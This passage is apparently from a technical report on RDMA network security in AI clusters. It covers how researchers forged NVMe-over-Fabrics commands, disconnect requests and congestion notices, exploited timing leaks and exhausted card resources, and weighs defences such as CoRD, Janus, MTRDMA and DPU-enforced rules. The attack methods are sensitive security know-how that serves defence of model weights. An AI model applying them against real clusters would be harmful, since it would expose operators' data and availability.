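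The receiving card checks the sender's network address, so an attacker on a different machine needs administrator rights to fake that address. On both kinds of network, Taranov and colleagues could temporarily give their own card the victim's address. InfiniBand's subnet manager took several seconds to correct it. A cluster that gives users full control of some of its machines should not rely on these addresses as proof of identity.

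### Why file permissions fail on a remote disk

The most serious consequence in *NeVerMore* concerns remote storage. Many clusters keep solid-state drives in dedicated storage servers and connect to them with NVMe over Fabrics, a protocol that can send disk commands over RDMA. A computer can mount such a drive like a local one, with an ordinary file system.

When a program writes to a file on this drive, the following happens:

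1. The program makes a system call, and the kernel checks the file's permissions and SELinux label.
2. The file system works out which disk block holds that part of the file.
3. The kernel's storage driver builds a command with the block number and the data.
4. The card sends the command to the storage server over a connection that the kernel owns.
5. The storage server writes the data to the block.

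The file's permissions and label are not used after the first step. The storage server receives a block number, but not the name of the file or of the user who requested the write. It relies on the kernel at the other end to have checked the permissions and label.

A forged command skips the first three steps and reaches the storage server, which accepts it because it appears to come from the kernel. Taranov and colleagues tested this with Linux's own storage driver and with SPDK, a library for storage programs that run outside the kernel. In both cases, a user without administrator rights could overwrite blocks on the remote disk.

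An intruder could use this to corrupt a checkpoint that SELinux bars the intruder's program from opening. The attack does not by itself reveal the weights, because the storage server sends its replies to the kernel's queue pair. But it could threaten secrecy indirectly, because file permissions and SELinux labels are also stored in disk blocks, and someone who can overwrite any block could change those protections on other files.

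Taranov and colleagues also found a way to falsify data as a program reads it. The storage server normally writes the requested blocks into the client's memory by RDMA. The attacker can write false data there first, and the client's card then discards the real data as a duplicate. The file on the disk stays intact, so a later inspection would find nothing wrong.

This second attack worked against SPDK, which registers its memory once and uses a single rkey for all of it. Linux's storage driver was mostly resistant because it registers each buffer briefly and withdraws access after the transfer, so an attacker would have to find the right key and address before then.

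NVMe over Fabrics authenticates the two machines only when they connect, so its login procedure doesn't stop a forged command sent later over the same connection. IPsec encrypts traffic between two network addresses, but it doesn't separate users who share a card, because it protects all their traffic under the same policy.

Linux's storage driver always lost its connection after a forged command and then reconnected automatically, so repeated disconnections without a network fault would give an operator reason to check for the attack. SPDK, however, stayed connected after a single forged packet. A serving program can also compare the weights it has loaded with a signed hash, which would detect changes made on the disk or during the read.

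### Possible repairs to the connection fault

Each repair that Taranov and colleagues discuss has a drawback.

| Repair | Drawback |
|---|---|
| Card firmware refuses a second local connection to the same destination | Connection setup could take longer, and a user could discover other users' destinations by trying them |
| Packets include the sender's queue pair number | The InfiniBand standard has to change |
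| Each packet carries cryptographic proof of its sender, as in the research design sRDMA | The standard and the cards have to change |
| Programmable network equipment checks the sender, as in Bedrock | The operator needs suitable cards and switches |
| The storage software authenticates each command | It cannot check an RDMA read before the card carries it out |
| A DPU presents the remote drive to the server as a local one | The operator needs a DPU |

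Adding the sender's number to each packet would take four bytes, about 0.1 per cent of a packet with 4,096 bytes of data. Ordinary users could not forge the number, because the card would fill it in, but an administrator on another machine could still fabricate the whole packet. Cryptographic authentication is therefore the more complete repair.

Running the storage connection on a DPU is the easiest complete change for an operator who already owns one. The server's users do not share the DPU's RDMA resources, so they cannot create a duplicate queue pair beside the storage connection. This protects only storage traffic, so other RDMA connections on the server need their own separation.

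Taranov and colleagues reported the faults to Mellanox, Broadcom, Intel and the NVMe working group before submitting their paper. The basic packet format has not changed since. *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* (2026) still describes RoCE v2 with the same transport header and no built-in encryption, and in 2025 Heer and colleagues judged the protocol's rkeys and sequence checks insufficient. A card maker could add a check for duplicate connections without changing the format, so operators should ask whether their firmware has one.

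### Forged disconnections and congestion notices

RDMA programs often open and close connections through a connection manager, part of which runs in the kernel. A disconnect request must include the connection's two secret 32-bit keys. Taranov and colleagues found that the kernel accepted these requests from any RDMA program on the network, not just from another machine's connection manager.

The keys were also weak because Linux derived them from one random number and a counter, so keys for successive connections were closely related. The researchers could recover the keys of local connections within an hour on a machine where they had an account. When they already knew the keys, they could break the connection between two machines from a third, without administrator rights.

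This attack affects availability, and IPsec does not prevent it. To defend against it, the kernel should accept requests only from the queue pair reserved for connection managers. Linux already makes a similar check for ordinary internet traffic over InfiniBand. On RoCE, an administrator on another machine could still forge that queue pair's number, so programs should also confirm a disconnect request with the other side. They have time to do so because the tested cards kept the connection open until the program closed it.

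Congestion notices have a similar weakness. When a network is busy, the receiving card sends the sender a notice to slow down, but nothing in the notice proves where it came from. With administrator rights on another machine, Taranov and colleagues forged these notices on a RoCE network and cut a connection's speed from 2,713 megabytes per second to 0.04. IPsec can block the forged notices, but Bedrock cannot because they look the same as real ones.

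### Timing leaks

A card keeps recently used connection details and memory translations in a small internal memory and fetches others from the server's main memory, which takes longer. In *Pythia*, Tsai, Payer and Zhang (2019) used this difference in delay to find out which data another client had read. The attacker sends requests that push the victim's entry out of the card's memory, then times a later read to see whether the victim has used that entry again. The attacker needs permission to read from the same server, but no account on it or on the victim's machine.

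A measurement took as little as 57 microseconds, and 97 per cent of the guesses were correct, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Tsai and colleagues tested four types of card, in their laboratory and in a public cloud, and also attacked Crail, a storage system that uses RDMA. They reported the leak to Mellanox and Crail's developers. The leak reveals access patterns but not the data itself, so it could show which part of a model a client was reading without exposing the weights. It comes from a cache that different users share, which newer cards still have. The surest protection is to keep users who don't trust each other on separate physical cards.

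### Resource exhaustion

A user can also deny service to others by using up a network card's connections, without forging packets or guessing keys. The 24-bit queue pair number allows about 16.8 million connections, but the Broadcom cards in *ReDMArk* supported only 32,707 and the Mellanox cards 261,359. Taranov and colleagues used up all of a card's connections with one program run from an ordinary local account, which blocked new connections for both user programs and the kernel. Linux's rdma cgroup can prevent this, but they found that few administrators knew about it.

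The cgroup's caps do not limit how heavily a program uses the card. Rothenberger and colleagues found that one or two machines could cut other clients' read speed to between an eighth and a tenth of normal. In *Noisy Neighbor*, Kim, Park and Kim (2025) tested whether virtual cards prevent this by giving each container its own on an NVIDIA BlueField-3, a recent DPU. The attacker controlled one container on the victim's server and another elsewhere, and followed the RDMA protocol throughout.

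Virtual cards keep separate lists of connections and memory regions, but they share the physical card's caches and processing units, so an attacker can slow a victim on the same card. The victim's bandwidth fell from 26.6 to 1.6 gigabits per second in one test, and its delay rose from 1.6 to 1,746 microseconds in another. When the attacker was limited to 4 gigabits per second, two other containers still lost 73 per cent of their normal performance, because many small requests can occupy the card without using much bandwidth.

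These attacks threaten the availability of a training or serving cluster, not the secrecy of its weights. Kim and colleagues propose software on the DPU that would measure each container's load on the card and slow down the heaviest users, but they have not built it. Until such a control exists, an operator who needs guaranteed performance should avoid sharing a physical card between important jobs and untrusted containers.

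## Can the operating system be put back in the path?

Engineers can put the kernel back in the path of every RDMA transfer that a local program starts, which adds one to two microseconds per message. This lets an administrator count, slow or refuse a program's transfers. It has no effect when a remote machine reads the memory, and it does not work with GPUs that post their own requests to the network card. The proposals range from CoRD, which sends every request through the kernel, to MTRDMA, which checks only the creation of queue pairs and memory regions.

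### Sending every request through the kernel

CoRD, which Planeta and colleagues published in 2025, replaces the driver through which a program normally reaches the card directly. A send then works like this:

1. The program calls the usual ibverbs function, ibv_post_send.
2. CoRD's driver packs the request into an ioctl system call, which setup operations already use.
3. The kernel runs any policy installed there, then passes the request to its own driver for the card.
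4. The kernel's driver queues the request and triggers the card.
5. The card reads the data straight from the program's memory, without an extra copy.

Posting a receive buffer and polling for completions take the same route. Existing programs run unmodified because the ibverbs interface stays the same. Linux already has a kernel RDMA driver, used mostly for storage traffic, so Planeta and colleagues had to add or change only about 250 lines in it and about 20 in the program's driver.

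A kernel with this prototype can create only CoRD queue pairs, so a program cannot fall back on kernel bypass. Planeta and colleagues regard this restriction as a simplification and plan to support both CoRD and ordinary queue pairs. The restriction is an advantage for security. If a kernel offered both, the administrator would need a rule about which programs may create ordinary queue pairs, which bypass the kernel.

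### What CoRD costs

Planeta and colleagues tested CoRD on eight servers in Oracle's cloud, with 100-gigabit RoCE cards, and on two virtual machines in Microsoft's Azure, with 200-gigabit InfiniBand cards. On the Oracle servers, CoRD added 1.0 to 1.9 microseconds to each message, regardless of size, and the Azure results were similar. The table gives the Oracle figures for RDMA writes.

| Message size | Latency with kernel bypass | Added by CoRD | Throughput with kernel bypass | Throughput with CoRD |
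|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 byte | 1.7 µs | 1.1 µs | 0.04 Gb/s | 0.01 Gb/s |
| 4 KiB | 3.0 µs | 1.0 µs | 98 Gb/s | 43 Gb/s |
| 32 KiB | 6.1 µs | 1.1 µs | 98 Gb/s | 98 Gb/s |
| 1 MiB | 89.2 µs | 1.1 µs | 98 Gb/s | 98 Gb/s |

Bulk copies of weights use large messages. The one-terabyte checkpoint in the earlier example needs at least 466 requests, so CoRD could add as little as a millisecond to a 20-second copy. It would slow mixture-of-experts models much more, because they send many small messages.

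CoRD slowed whole applications only slightly in most tests. On Azure, a standard suite of supercomputing benchmarks ran about as fast with CoRD as with kernel bypass, but took up to twice as long using ordinary internet protocols over the same cards. The largest slowdown was on the Oracle servers, where the smallest of four problems for Gromacs, a molecular dynamics program, took 30.8 per cent longer with CoRD than with kernel bypass. Each process in that run sent about 56,000 packets a second. The other three problems took between 0.7 and 3.7 per cent longer.

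These figures overstate the loss in one respect, because Planeta and colleagues made processes on the same server communicate through the network card instead of shared memory. But they expect CoRD to do much worse on hundreds of servers in a leading supercomputer, and large training clusters are at least that big. None of their benchmarks used GPUs. Their results suggest that CoRD is practical for a small cluster that sends large messages, but how much it would slow a large training run is unknown.

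### Counting, capping and delaying transfers

Planeta and colleagues wrote a monitor, a rate limiter and a simple form of congestion control to show what the kernel could do from this position.

The monitor records how many bytes and packets each process sends. Unlike the card's counters, it could therefore identify the process behind a large transfer, but only if that process sent the data itself.

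The rate limiter caps the traffic of a cgroup. If a message would take the group over its limit, the kernel briefly puts the process to sleep. The limiter added about 0.3 microseconds per message even when no limit was in force. In one test, nine processes with 64 queue pairs each crowded out nine processes with one each, because the card divides bandwidth among queue pairs. Capping the first nine at 4 gigabits per second per process raised each of the other nine to about 6.9 gigabits per second.

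A similar cap on a serving program would stretch the 20-second theft to about half an hour, which would give an operator time to respond to an alarm. The cap would be usable only where the program's normal outgoing traffic fits under it.

The congestion control policy delays each send by a few microseconds. On one Gromacs problem that suffered from congestion, it cut the running time by up to 10 per cent compared with kernel bypass. The improvement came from the delay, since CoRD without a delay was slightly slower than kernel bypass. On two other problems the delay made no significant difference, and on the smallest it increased the running time.

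### Could SELinux check each transfer there?

Planeta and colleagues cite SELinux as an example of a policy that the kernel could enforce, but they did not test an access rule. CoRD would be well placed in the kernel to apply such a rule, much like the socket_sendmsg hook for ordinary sockets.

When a CoRD request arrives, the kernel knows which process made it and what label that process has. From the queue pair it can find the remote machine. The request itself contains the type of operation, the local address and the length, and for a one-sided operation also the remote address and rkey. With an invented object class, a rule could be:

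`allow serving_t weight_servers_t:rdma_peer { send write };`

Linux has no such class and no hook at this point, so kernel developers would have to add both. The check should take little time, because SELinux caches recent decisions.

However, the kernel could enforce a rule about destinations without CoRD. It receives the remote machine's address when the program connects the queue pair, so a new setup hook could apply the rule then without slowing any transfer. A check on every request could also allow writes to a machine while blocking reads from it, and could apply a policy change to the program's next request. Applying policy changes this way would be useful on RoCE, where SELinux cannot currently cut an open connection, although a request already in the card's queue could still carry up to two gigabytes.

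The kernel still could not determine whether the data are weights, because memory has no label of its own. Even if developers labeled memory regions, a compromised program could copy the weights into a region with a different label.

Scanning the data would be slow. In a 2023 preprint on CoRD, Planeta and colleagues measured the effect of having a program copy each message an extra time. The extra copy added up to 140 microseconds per mebibyte, while sending a mebibyte at 100 gigabits per second takes 84 microseconds. A scan might take less time than a copy, but an intruder could defeat it by encrypting the weights first. A label check at this point would therefore have to govern which program may send to which machine, as InfiniBand's partition labels do.

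### Kernel services that share connections

LITE and KRCORE also put the kernel on the data path, but their purpose is to let programs share RDMA connections.

LITE, which Tsai and Zhang introduced in 2017, keeps a pool of connections in the kernel and offers programs simple calls to read or write remote memory. Programs written for ibverbs have to change to use it. *KRCORE* (Wei, Lu and colleagues, 2022) reports that, with LITE, connecting to a machine outside the pool took two milliseconds. Keeping connections to every machine avoids that delay, but in a cluster of 10,000 machines it would take at least 1.5 gigabytes of memory on each one.

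LITE can also be slow with small messages. *Storm* (2019) reports that its system, which accesses remote data structures from user space, outperformed an improved version of LITE by up to 17.1 times. It attributes LITE's slowness to kernel overheads and to sharing between kernel and program threads. CoRD avoids this sharing because each program keeps its own queue pairs.

KRCORE is a kernel module that opens a connection in 5.4 microseconds, compared with 15.7 milliseconds with ordinary verbs. It uses a card feature that lets one queue pair communicate with many machines, and shares these queue pairs between programs. Each system call takes about one microsecond, which makes one-sided operations 25 to 46 per cent slower when a program waits for each to finish. When 240 clients sent requests in batches, KRCORE matched the peak throughput of kernel bypass for one-sided reads but was 20 per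 cent slower for two-sided messages.

Because programs share a queue pair, KRCORE must check every request before posting it. One malformed request would put the queue pair into an error state and disconnect every program that uses it. The module checks the operation code, the room left in the queue, and whether the local and remote memory regions are valid. It looks up remote regions in a table that other machines' kernels maintain, and caches the results for about a second.

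Wei and colleagues built this table to keep connections working, but it could also support MAC. If each entry included a label, the requesting machine's kernel could compare the program's label with the remote memory's label for a one-sided read. None of the other designs offers a natural place for this comparison. The machine that holds the weights would have to trust every requesting kernel to make the comparison correctly, and the label would apply to the memory region rather than to the data in it.

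### Routers in user space

*FreeFlow* (Kim, Yu and colleagues, 2019) puts a trusted software router, instead of the kernel, between containers and the card. The router runs on each server and owns the real queue pairs. A library in each container forwards RDMA calls to the router, which posts them to the card. The router and the container share the memory that holds the data, so large messages need no extra copy.

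The router can apply a policy to each request. Kim, Yu and colleagues implemented a rate limit for each queue pair and stored the limits centrally for the whole cluster. In tests with the machine learning library TensorFlow and the data processing system Spark, applications ran almost as fast as with direct RDMA. The main drawback is that one processor core on each server does nothing but poll for messages between the containers and the router.

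Microsoft's *High performance container networking* explains that containers do not need direct access to the card. An administrator could therefore use SELinux to reserve the card's device file for the router, on both InfiniBand and RoCE. But the router creates the queue pairs, so SELinux's check on partition keys would use the router's label for every container. To treat containers differently, the router would have to apply the rules itself. It would then be part of the security mechanism, and a flaw in it could expose every container on the server.

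Google's Snap (2019) also moves host networking into a user-space service. Planeta and colleagues group it with FreeFlow and LITE as designs that dedicate processor cores to the data path, and they argue that a system call is a better use of resources. Their measurements support this for large messages. A dedicated core is occupied whether the network is busy or idle, while CoRD adds almost no overhead when a program sends little.

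### Checking only the creation of resources

MTRDMA leaves transfers on the ordinary bypass path. Wang and colleagues designed it for the narrower problem of one tenant (a customer or group sharing the card) creating so many queue pairs or memory regions that the card slows down for everyone. A library intercepts the calls that create these objects and refuses any that would put the tenant's total over its quota.

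The library runs inside the tenant's own process, where the tenant can tamper with it. Wang and colleagues chose this position by elimination. The system had to work with unmodified programs, kernels and drivers on ordinary cards, without changing the data path. It also had to refuse a request before the card stores the new object, because software cannot evict the object afterwards. A separate supervisor process would meet these requirements, but querying it takes 20 to 35 microseconds, compared with about 0.13 microseconds for a check inside the process.

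Their case against a supervisor is weaker than these two numbers suggest. Creating a queue pair took about 240 microseconds without MTRDMA and 276 with it, so the measured difference is as large as the delay they reject, although individual results varied widely. A better objection is that a shared supervisor would make tenants wait for one another when many connections open at once. Still, *SocksDirect* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2019) used a trusted daemon to control which connections programs may open, and the processes then exchange data directly. An operator who is free to modify the kernel could put the check there, out of the tenant's reach.

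MTRDMA works well against the problem it addresses. On a 100-gigabit card, one tenant with 100 queue pairs cut another's throughput from 91.5 to 5.0 gigabits per second. With quotas in force, the second tenant kept 91.45. A flood of small memory regions cut throughput from 90.4 to 21.4 gigabits per second, and MTRDMA restored it to 90.3.

Wang and colleagues describe the system as "a resource-containment layer rather than a security boundary", and their own tests show why. A program that called the card maker's functions directly created 19 of the 20 queue pairs it asked for, while MTRDMA's count stayed at zero. Another used hand-written system calls and created all 20. To limit the damage, they add controls outside the tenant's process:

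- A guard on the device file blocks programs that have not loaded the library.
- The kernel's rdma cgroup caps the total number of objects. With a cap of 20, a program that evaded the library got 9 of the 100 queue pairs it requested.
- A daemon compares MTRDMA's counts with the kernel's and corrects any difference within about a second.

None of this would stop an intruder from stealing weights. Sending a whole checkpoint takes only one queue pair and one memory region, and any quota that lets the serving program work would allow both.

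### When a remote machine reads the memory

CoRD, LITE, KRCORE and FreeFlow all check requests on the machine that posts them. If a serving program sends or writes weights to another machine, the check runs on the machine that holds the weights. If the other machine reads the weights instead, it posts the request, so the check runs there or not at all.

In latency tests, Planeta and colleagues ran CoRD only on the machine that held the data. Remote reads took no longer than with kernel bypass, because that machine's processor took no part in them. In the checkpoint example, the intruder's second machine posts all the read requests. The program's memory registration and queue pair connection would go through CoRD on the serving machine, but CoRD's monitor would not count any of the terabyte and its rate limiter would not slow the copy. The reads would also bypass FreeFlow's router on the serving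 machine for the same reason.

*A Double-Edged Sword* (Tsai and Zhang, 2019) identifies this as a basic limit of one-sided communication, including direct access to GPU memory. The target's software cannot tell who read or changed its data, so it cannot hold anyone accountable. The paper suggests checking requests at the sender, in a layer such as LITE, or adding security features to the receiver's network card.

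Checking at the sender works only if every machine that can reach the weights has a trustworthy kernel or router. An intruder with administrator rights on one of them can remove that machine's check. Mixed clusters have the same weakness, because FreeFlow can communicate with machines that run ordinary RDMA.

An operator could close much of this gap by combining CoRD with a kernel that refuses, at setup, to register memory for remote reads or atomic operations (which return the old value). Weights could then leave over RDMA only through sends and writes that the local kernel handles. SELinux has no hook for registration, so this refusal too would need new kernel code.

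Some software would have to change. For example, storage systems that save a checkpoint by reading it from the client's memory would need the client to send it instead. The rule would also leave remote writes unchecked on the receiving side, so another machine could still corrupt the weights. Refusing remote writes as well would leave only two-sided messages, which CoRD can check at both ends.

### When a GPU posts its own requests

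CoRD can handle GPUDirect RDMA in principle, as long as a processor thread posts the requests. The kernel checks the request without touching the data, so it makes little difference whether the address refers to main memory or GPU memory.

With GPU-initiated networking, the GPU writes to the network card's doorbell register itself, so CoRD has no system call to intercept. But CoRD's prototype does not give programs direct access to the card, so a program would have no doorbell to pass to the GPU. GPU-initiated networking should therefore fail under the prototype rather than bypass the check.

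NCCL's proxy mode, in which a CPU thread posts requests for the GPU, would be the natural replacement for direct mode. CoRD would also fix proxy mode's main security weakness, because an intruder could no longer avoid the kernel by switching back to direct mode. The slowdown could be large, because CoRD's delay would add to proxy mode's, and mixture-of-experts models send the small messages that CoRD handles worst. An operator who cannot accept this slowdown has to enforce the rule outside the host's software, in the network card or the network.

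None of these systems can check a transfer over NVLink, which involves no network card.

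## Can the network card enforce access rules?

A programmable network card can check every RDMA packet that enters or leaves a server and drop those that break an access control list (ACL), a set of rules that allow or deny traffic based on packet fields. Janus, which Chen and colleagues presented in February 2026, does this at 200 gigabits per second. It can let another machine read the weights in a server's memory but not change them. However, the card has no access to SELinux labels, so an operator has to write the card's rules separately from the SELinux policy.

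### Why the card is a good checkpoint

CoRD and similar designs check a request on the machine that posts it, so a server that holds weights cannot use them to check another machine's reads. The server's network card can check those reads, because each request has to reach the card before any data leaves. Requests that a GPU posts directly also go through the card.

The card also handles RDMA traffic between two tenants of the same server. This traffic reaches a switch only if the server sends it out and back, which adds delay.

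A DPU has its own processors and operating system, so a cloud provider can manage the DPU while a customer administers the host. An intruder with administrator rights on the host can turn off SELinux, but should need to break into the DPU separately to change its rules.

This separation depends on the DPU's settings. NVIDIA documents three modes for its BlueField cards. In NIC mode, the default for models sold as SuperNICs, the card's Arm processors are inactive and it works as an ordinary network card. In DPU mode, the Arm processors control the card's resources and, according to NVIDIA's *Modes of Operation*, manage a virtual switch that all the host's traffic passes through. NVIDIA classes the host as trusted in both modes. Only the third, Zero Trust mode, restricts what the host can do to the card, so it is the mode for operators who expect intruders to take over the host.

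The operator also has to put the rules on the right card, because a GPU server has several. NVIDIA says cloud providers already use DPUs to control the front-end network, which connects users and applications to the cluster, while SuperNICs carry traffic between GPUs. Rules on the front-end DPU do not cover model weights that leave through a SuperNIC.

NVIDIA's answer is BlueField Astra, which it announced at the CES trade show in 2026 for the Vera Rubin NVL72. Astra connects each SuperNIC directly to the server's DPU. The DPU installs the rules, the SuperNIC's hardware applies them, and the host's users cannot view or change them. On older servers, the operator would need a way to enforce rules on every card that carries RDMA.

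### What a Janus rule can match

Ordinary firewall rules cannot separate an RDMA read from a write, so Janus adds fields that identify the operation.

| Traffic | Fields for the two machines | Fields for the operation |
|---|---|---|
| Connection requests and disconnections | IP addresses and ports on RoCE; network addresses called GIDs and LIDs on InfiniBand | Message type and both queue pair numbers |
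| Transfers | The same | Operation code, destination queue pair number and memory address |

The first row covers messages that RDMA's connection managers send over the network. Two programs can avoid these messages by exchanging their queue pair numbers another way, so an operator should not rely on connection rules alone. The transfer rules still apply to these programs.

Chen and colleagues leave out the rkey, the sequence number and the length of the transfer, because these do not identify a connection. Without the length, a rule can limit only where a read starts. A single read can cover two gigabytes, so it could start inside the permitted range and continue past it. The card's ordinary check still stops the read at the end of the memory region, so software should register weights in a region of their own.

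Janus checks each packet separately, but only the first packet of a large write contains a memory address. Dropping that packet should be enough to stop an ordinary write, because the receiving card rejects packets that arrive out of sequence.

### A rule that allows reads but not writes

Suppose a server at 10.0.1.50 holds 140 gigabytes of weights in its main memory, and a serving node at 10.0.1.20 needs to read them. In Janus's language, with invented addresses and queue pair numbers, an operator could write:

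```
policy read_weights {
  predicate = match(sip = 10.0.1.20) & match(dip = 10.0.1.50) &
              match(dport = 4791) & match(dQPN in {200, 201}) &
              match(opcode in {READ}) &
              match(VA in [0x7f0000000000, 0x7f2098a677ff])
  action = allow
}

policy deny_rest {
  predicate = match(dip = 10.0.1.50) & match(dport = 4791) &
              match(opcode = any)
  action = deny
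}

apply(read_weights, deny_rest)
```

The first policy lets the serving node, identified by its source address (sip), read the range that holds the weights through two of the server's queue pairs. The second matches any source, queue pair or address, so it denies everything else, including writes from the serving node and reads from any other machine. If the server also fetches data from elsewhere over RDMA, it needs more policies to allow the replies.

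These policies cover only packets that arrive at the server. A compromised program on the server could still write the weights to another machine, so the operator also has to limit where outgoing packets can go. With rules in both directions, the intruder in the earlier checkpoint example could copy the file only to machines that were already allowed to have the weights.

Queue pair numbers usually change when a program reconnects. The operator can update the rule each time, or allow any queue pair and rely on the other fields.

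Rules this detailed are easy to get wrong. Chen and colleagues describe their main example as a policy that lets one node read a range of memory, but the printed policy has the action "deny". They suggest adapting tools that check ordinary firewall rules for errors and conflicts.

### Which attacks these rules stop

Chen and colleagues trust the DPUs, the switches and the operator who writes the rules. They consider three attackers: an ordinary user with a machine to themselves, someone with administrator rights on a separate machine who can forge any packet, and an ordinary user who shares a server with the victim.

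They wrote policies of 17 to 32 lines each against five known attacks: floods of atomic operations, floods of connection requests, forged disconnections, injected packets and unauthorised memory access. Most of the policies allow only named machines and queue pairs.

Janus can also help against forged source addresses. It checks outgoing packets, so the DPU on the attacker's server can drop any packet whose source address does not belong to that server. This works only if every server has a trusted DPU that enforces this rule.

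The policies are weaker against an attacker on the victim's machine who creates a duplicate queue pair, as Taranov and colleagues did. If the attacker and victim share an IP address, the rule that allows the victim's packets also allows the attacker's, so users who don't trust each other still need separate virtual cards with their own addresses.

### How BlueField-3 checks a packet

Janus runs on NVIDIA's BlueField-3, which combines a network card, an Arm processor and a data-path accelerator. The accelerator is a processor with many slow threads, of which programs can use 190. Janus manages its rules on the Arm processor and checks packets on the accelerator:

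1. The card assigns the packet to an accelerator thread. All packets from one connection go to the same thread, because RDMA handles reordered packets poorly.
2. The thread reads the packet's header and searches a small table of rules that it has used recently.
3. If it finds no match, it searches the complete table and copies the matching rule into the small one.
4. It drops the packet or lets it continue.

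Much of the design is about memory speed. Each rule takes 16 bytes, so a table of 64 rules fits in the thread's own one-kilobyte cache. Reading from that cache takes 12.8 nanoseconds, compared with 69 from the accelerator's main memory and 318 from the Arm processor's memory.

Janus keeps the complete rule table in the accelerator's memory, where lookups are faster, and incoming packets in the Arm processor's memory, which has more bandwidth. This arrangement achieved up to 7.32 times the throughput of the alternatives.

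Throughput also depends on how connections are assigned to threads. With a fixed assignment, 60 of 128 threads were overloaded while the other 68 were mostly idle. Sending new connections to the least busy thread raised throughput by about 73 per cent.

### Changing the rules while traffic flows

A central controller turns the operator's policies into rules and sends them to each DPU. The DPU's Arm processor writes them into a second copy of the rule table while threads keep checking packets against the first. When the new copy is complete, all the threads switch to it together, so no packet is checked against a partly updated policy. Janus reserves some threads for updates, because an update would otherwise interrupt a thread's packet checks for tens of microseconds.

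In a test, Chen and colleagues added 100 rules that blocked traffic already in progress. The traffic continued at full speed until the rules took effect, then stopped completely. An operator could therefore cut a compromised program's existing RoCE connections without finding and killing the process. SELinux can cut existing connections only on InfiniBand.

### What Janus costs

The tests used two servers joined directly by a 200-gigabit link, with 300,000 rules installed. One workload imitated the large packets of model training, and the other imitated queries to a key-value store, with packets of 88 to 1,480 bytes. The latency figures are 99th percentiles, so 99 per cent of packets took no longer than the time given.

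| System | Training throughput | Training latency | Key-value throughput | Key-value latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No access rules | 197 Gb/s | 3.64 µs | 121 Gb/s | 3.65 µs |
| Janus | 195 Gb/s | 4.33 µs | 102 Gb/s | 4.5 µs |
| FreeFlow (software router) | 24.6 Gb/s | 64.93 µs | 11.81 Gb/s | 57.56 µs |
| Bedrock (switch) | 198 Gb/s | 7.06 µs | 19.2 Gb/s | 7.05 µs |

For large packets, Janus reduced throughput by 1 per cent and added 0.7 microseconds of delay, so a bulk copy of weights would hardly slow down. For small packets, it reduced throughput by 16 per cent, which matters more for mixture-of-experts models.

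Janus achieved up to 8.63 times FreeFlow's throughput. Its latency was about 39 per cent lower than Bedrock's. Chen and colleagues describe it as up to 63.1 per cent lower, but their figures show that Bedrock's latency was 63 per cent higher than Janus's, which is not the same thing. They attribute Bedrock's delay to sending traffic between tenants of the same server through the switch. Janus's advantage should therefore be smaller for traffic that has to cross a switch anyway.

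### Links faster than 200 gigabits

Current servers have much faster links than the one in these tests. NVIDIA says each compute tray of a Vera Rubin NVL72 has one 800-gigabit-per-second path through its BlueField-4 and four 1.6-terabit-per-second paths for traffic between GPUs. Each GPU path is eight times as fast as Janus's test link, and the tray's five paths combined are 36 times as fast.

BlueField-3's accelerator could not keep up with small packets even at 200 gigabits per second, with or without rules. Newer accelerators will be faster, but software that handles every packet has to speed up as much as the links do. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that fixed circuits in the network card would be a better place to check the rules. NVIDIA uses this approach in Astra, where software on BlueField-4 sets the policy and the SuperNICs' hardware enforces it.

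Hardware rules are less expressive than Janus's. NVIDIA's *Matching RoCE IB BTH opcode/dest_qp* shows that rules on existing NVIDIA cards can match a RoCE packet's operation code and destination queue pair. These two fields are enough to separate reads from writes on one connection. But the driver code in *net/mlx5*, a patch for the packet-processing library DPDK, rejects rules that match any other field of the same header, including the partition key.

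NVIDIA's example sends the matching packets to an ordinary receive queue. Before relying on such a rule to block RDMA, an operator should test whether it also applies to packets bound for the card's RDMA circuits.

### 1RMA: a permission for each process and operation

Google took a different approach by redesigning the card. In 2020, Singhvi, Akella and colleagues, in *1RMA*, described a 100-gigabit card that Google had deployed in its production datacentres. It has no connections and moves at most four kilobytes in each operation. Software does much of the work that a standard RDMA card does:

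| Task | Standard RDMA | 1RMA |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping operations in order | Card | Software |
| Recovering from failures | Card | Software |
| Controlling congestion | Card and network | Card and software |
| Replacing security keys | No support | Card |

The card keeps the tasks that software could not do fast enough, such as moving data, encrypting it and checking permissions. A simpler card should also be easier to test, and testability is one of Anderson's requirements for a security mechanism.

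Each memory region has a secret key, from which the server derives a different key for each permitted use:

`derived key = AES(region key; client's address, process number, operation type)`

The server's software gives a client its derived key over an encrypted channel, and the client signs its requests with that key. When a request arrives, the server's network card recalculates the key from the request's details and rejects the request if the signature does not match. A key for reading weights therefore does not permit writing them, and another process on the same machine cannot use it.

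The process number is trustworthy because the client's kernel driver stores it in the card, where the program cannot change it. The card then adds the number to every request. Standard RDMA packets contain nothing similar.

The owner of a region can also revoke every earlier permission for that region by installing a new region key, without affecting other regions. But an intruder with administrator rights on a permitted client can impersonate any process on that client. 1RMA also requires Google's own card and software, so it cannot be added to an existing RoCE cluster.

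### An open card and a storage client on a DPU

BlueField is a closed system, so outside engineers cannot add checks to its fixed circuits. This is one reason Heer and colleagues built RoCE BALBOA, the open 100-gigabit RoCE implementation described earlier. To show what an open card allows, they added a small neural network that scans a copy of each incoming packet's contents for malicious programs. The scan finishes before the card has processed the packet's headers, so it adds no delay.

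The network detected 97.83 per cent of cases in which whole packets contained a malicious program, and 89.35 per cent of those in which the program was embedded in a larger message. It marks suspicious packets and can alert software on the host, which decides what to do with them. BALBOA does not enforce an access policy, and it inspects incoming data, so it would not detect outgoing weights. An engineer could put an access check in the same place, and the card's existing connection table could hold a label for each connection.

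Zhu and colleagues moved a storage system onto a BlueField-3 DPU, which registers the buffers and exchanges the memory keys (rkeys) with the storage server. A program on the host doesn't need an rkey for storage, so an intruder who controls the program has no storage rkey to steal.

The short-lived, narrow rkeys that Zhu and colleagues suggest would go further, but they have not built or measured them.

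Large transfers ran at about 10 to 11 gibibytes per second with four drives, whether the client was on the host or the DPU. Small operations were 20 to 40 per cent slower on the DPU. In these tests the data stopped in the DPU's memory, so the results don't include the time needed to move weights from there to the host or a GPU.

### What the card cannot check

Neither the kernel nor the card can identify the data in an address range, so an intruder who controls the serving program can copy weights into any buffer that other machines are allowed to read. The card's rules therefore protect weights best when they limit which machines a server may exchange any data with.

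The operator also has to trust the card. BlueField-4 has a 64-core processor and runs networking, storage and security services, which is far more software than anyone can test completely. A DPU can also have access to the host's memory, which Argus, an NVIDIA security service, uses to look for signs of an attack. An intruder who took over the DPU could remove the access rules and might be able to read weights from the host's memory. Running few services on the DPU that enforces the rules would reduce this risk.

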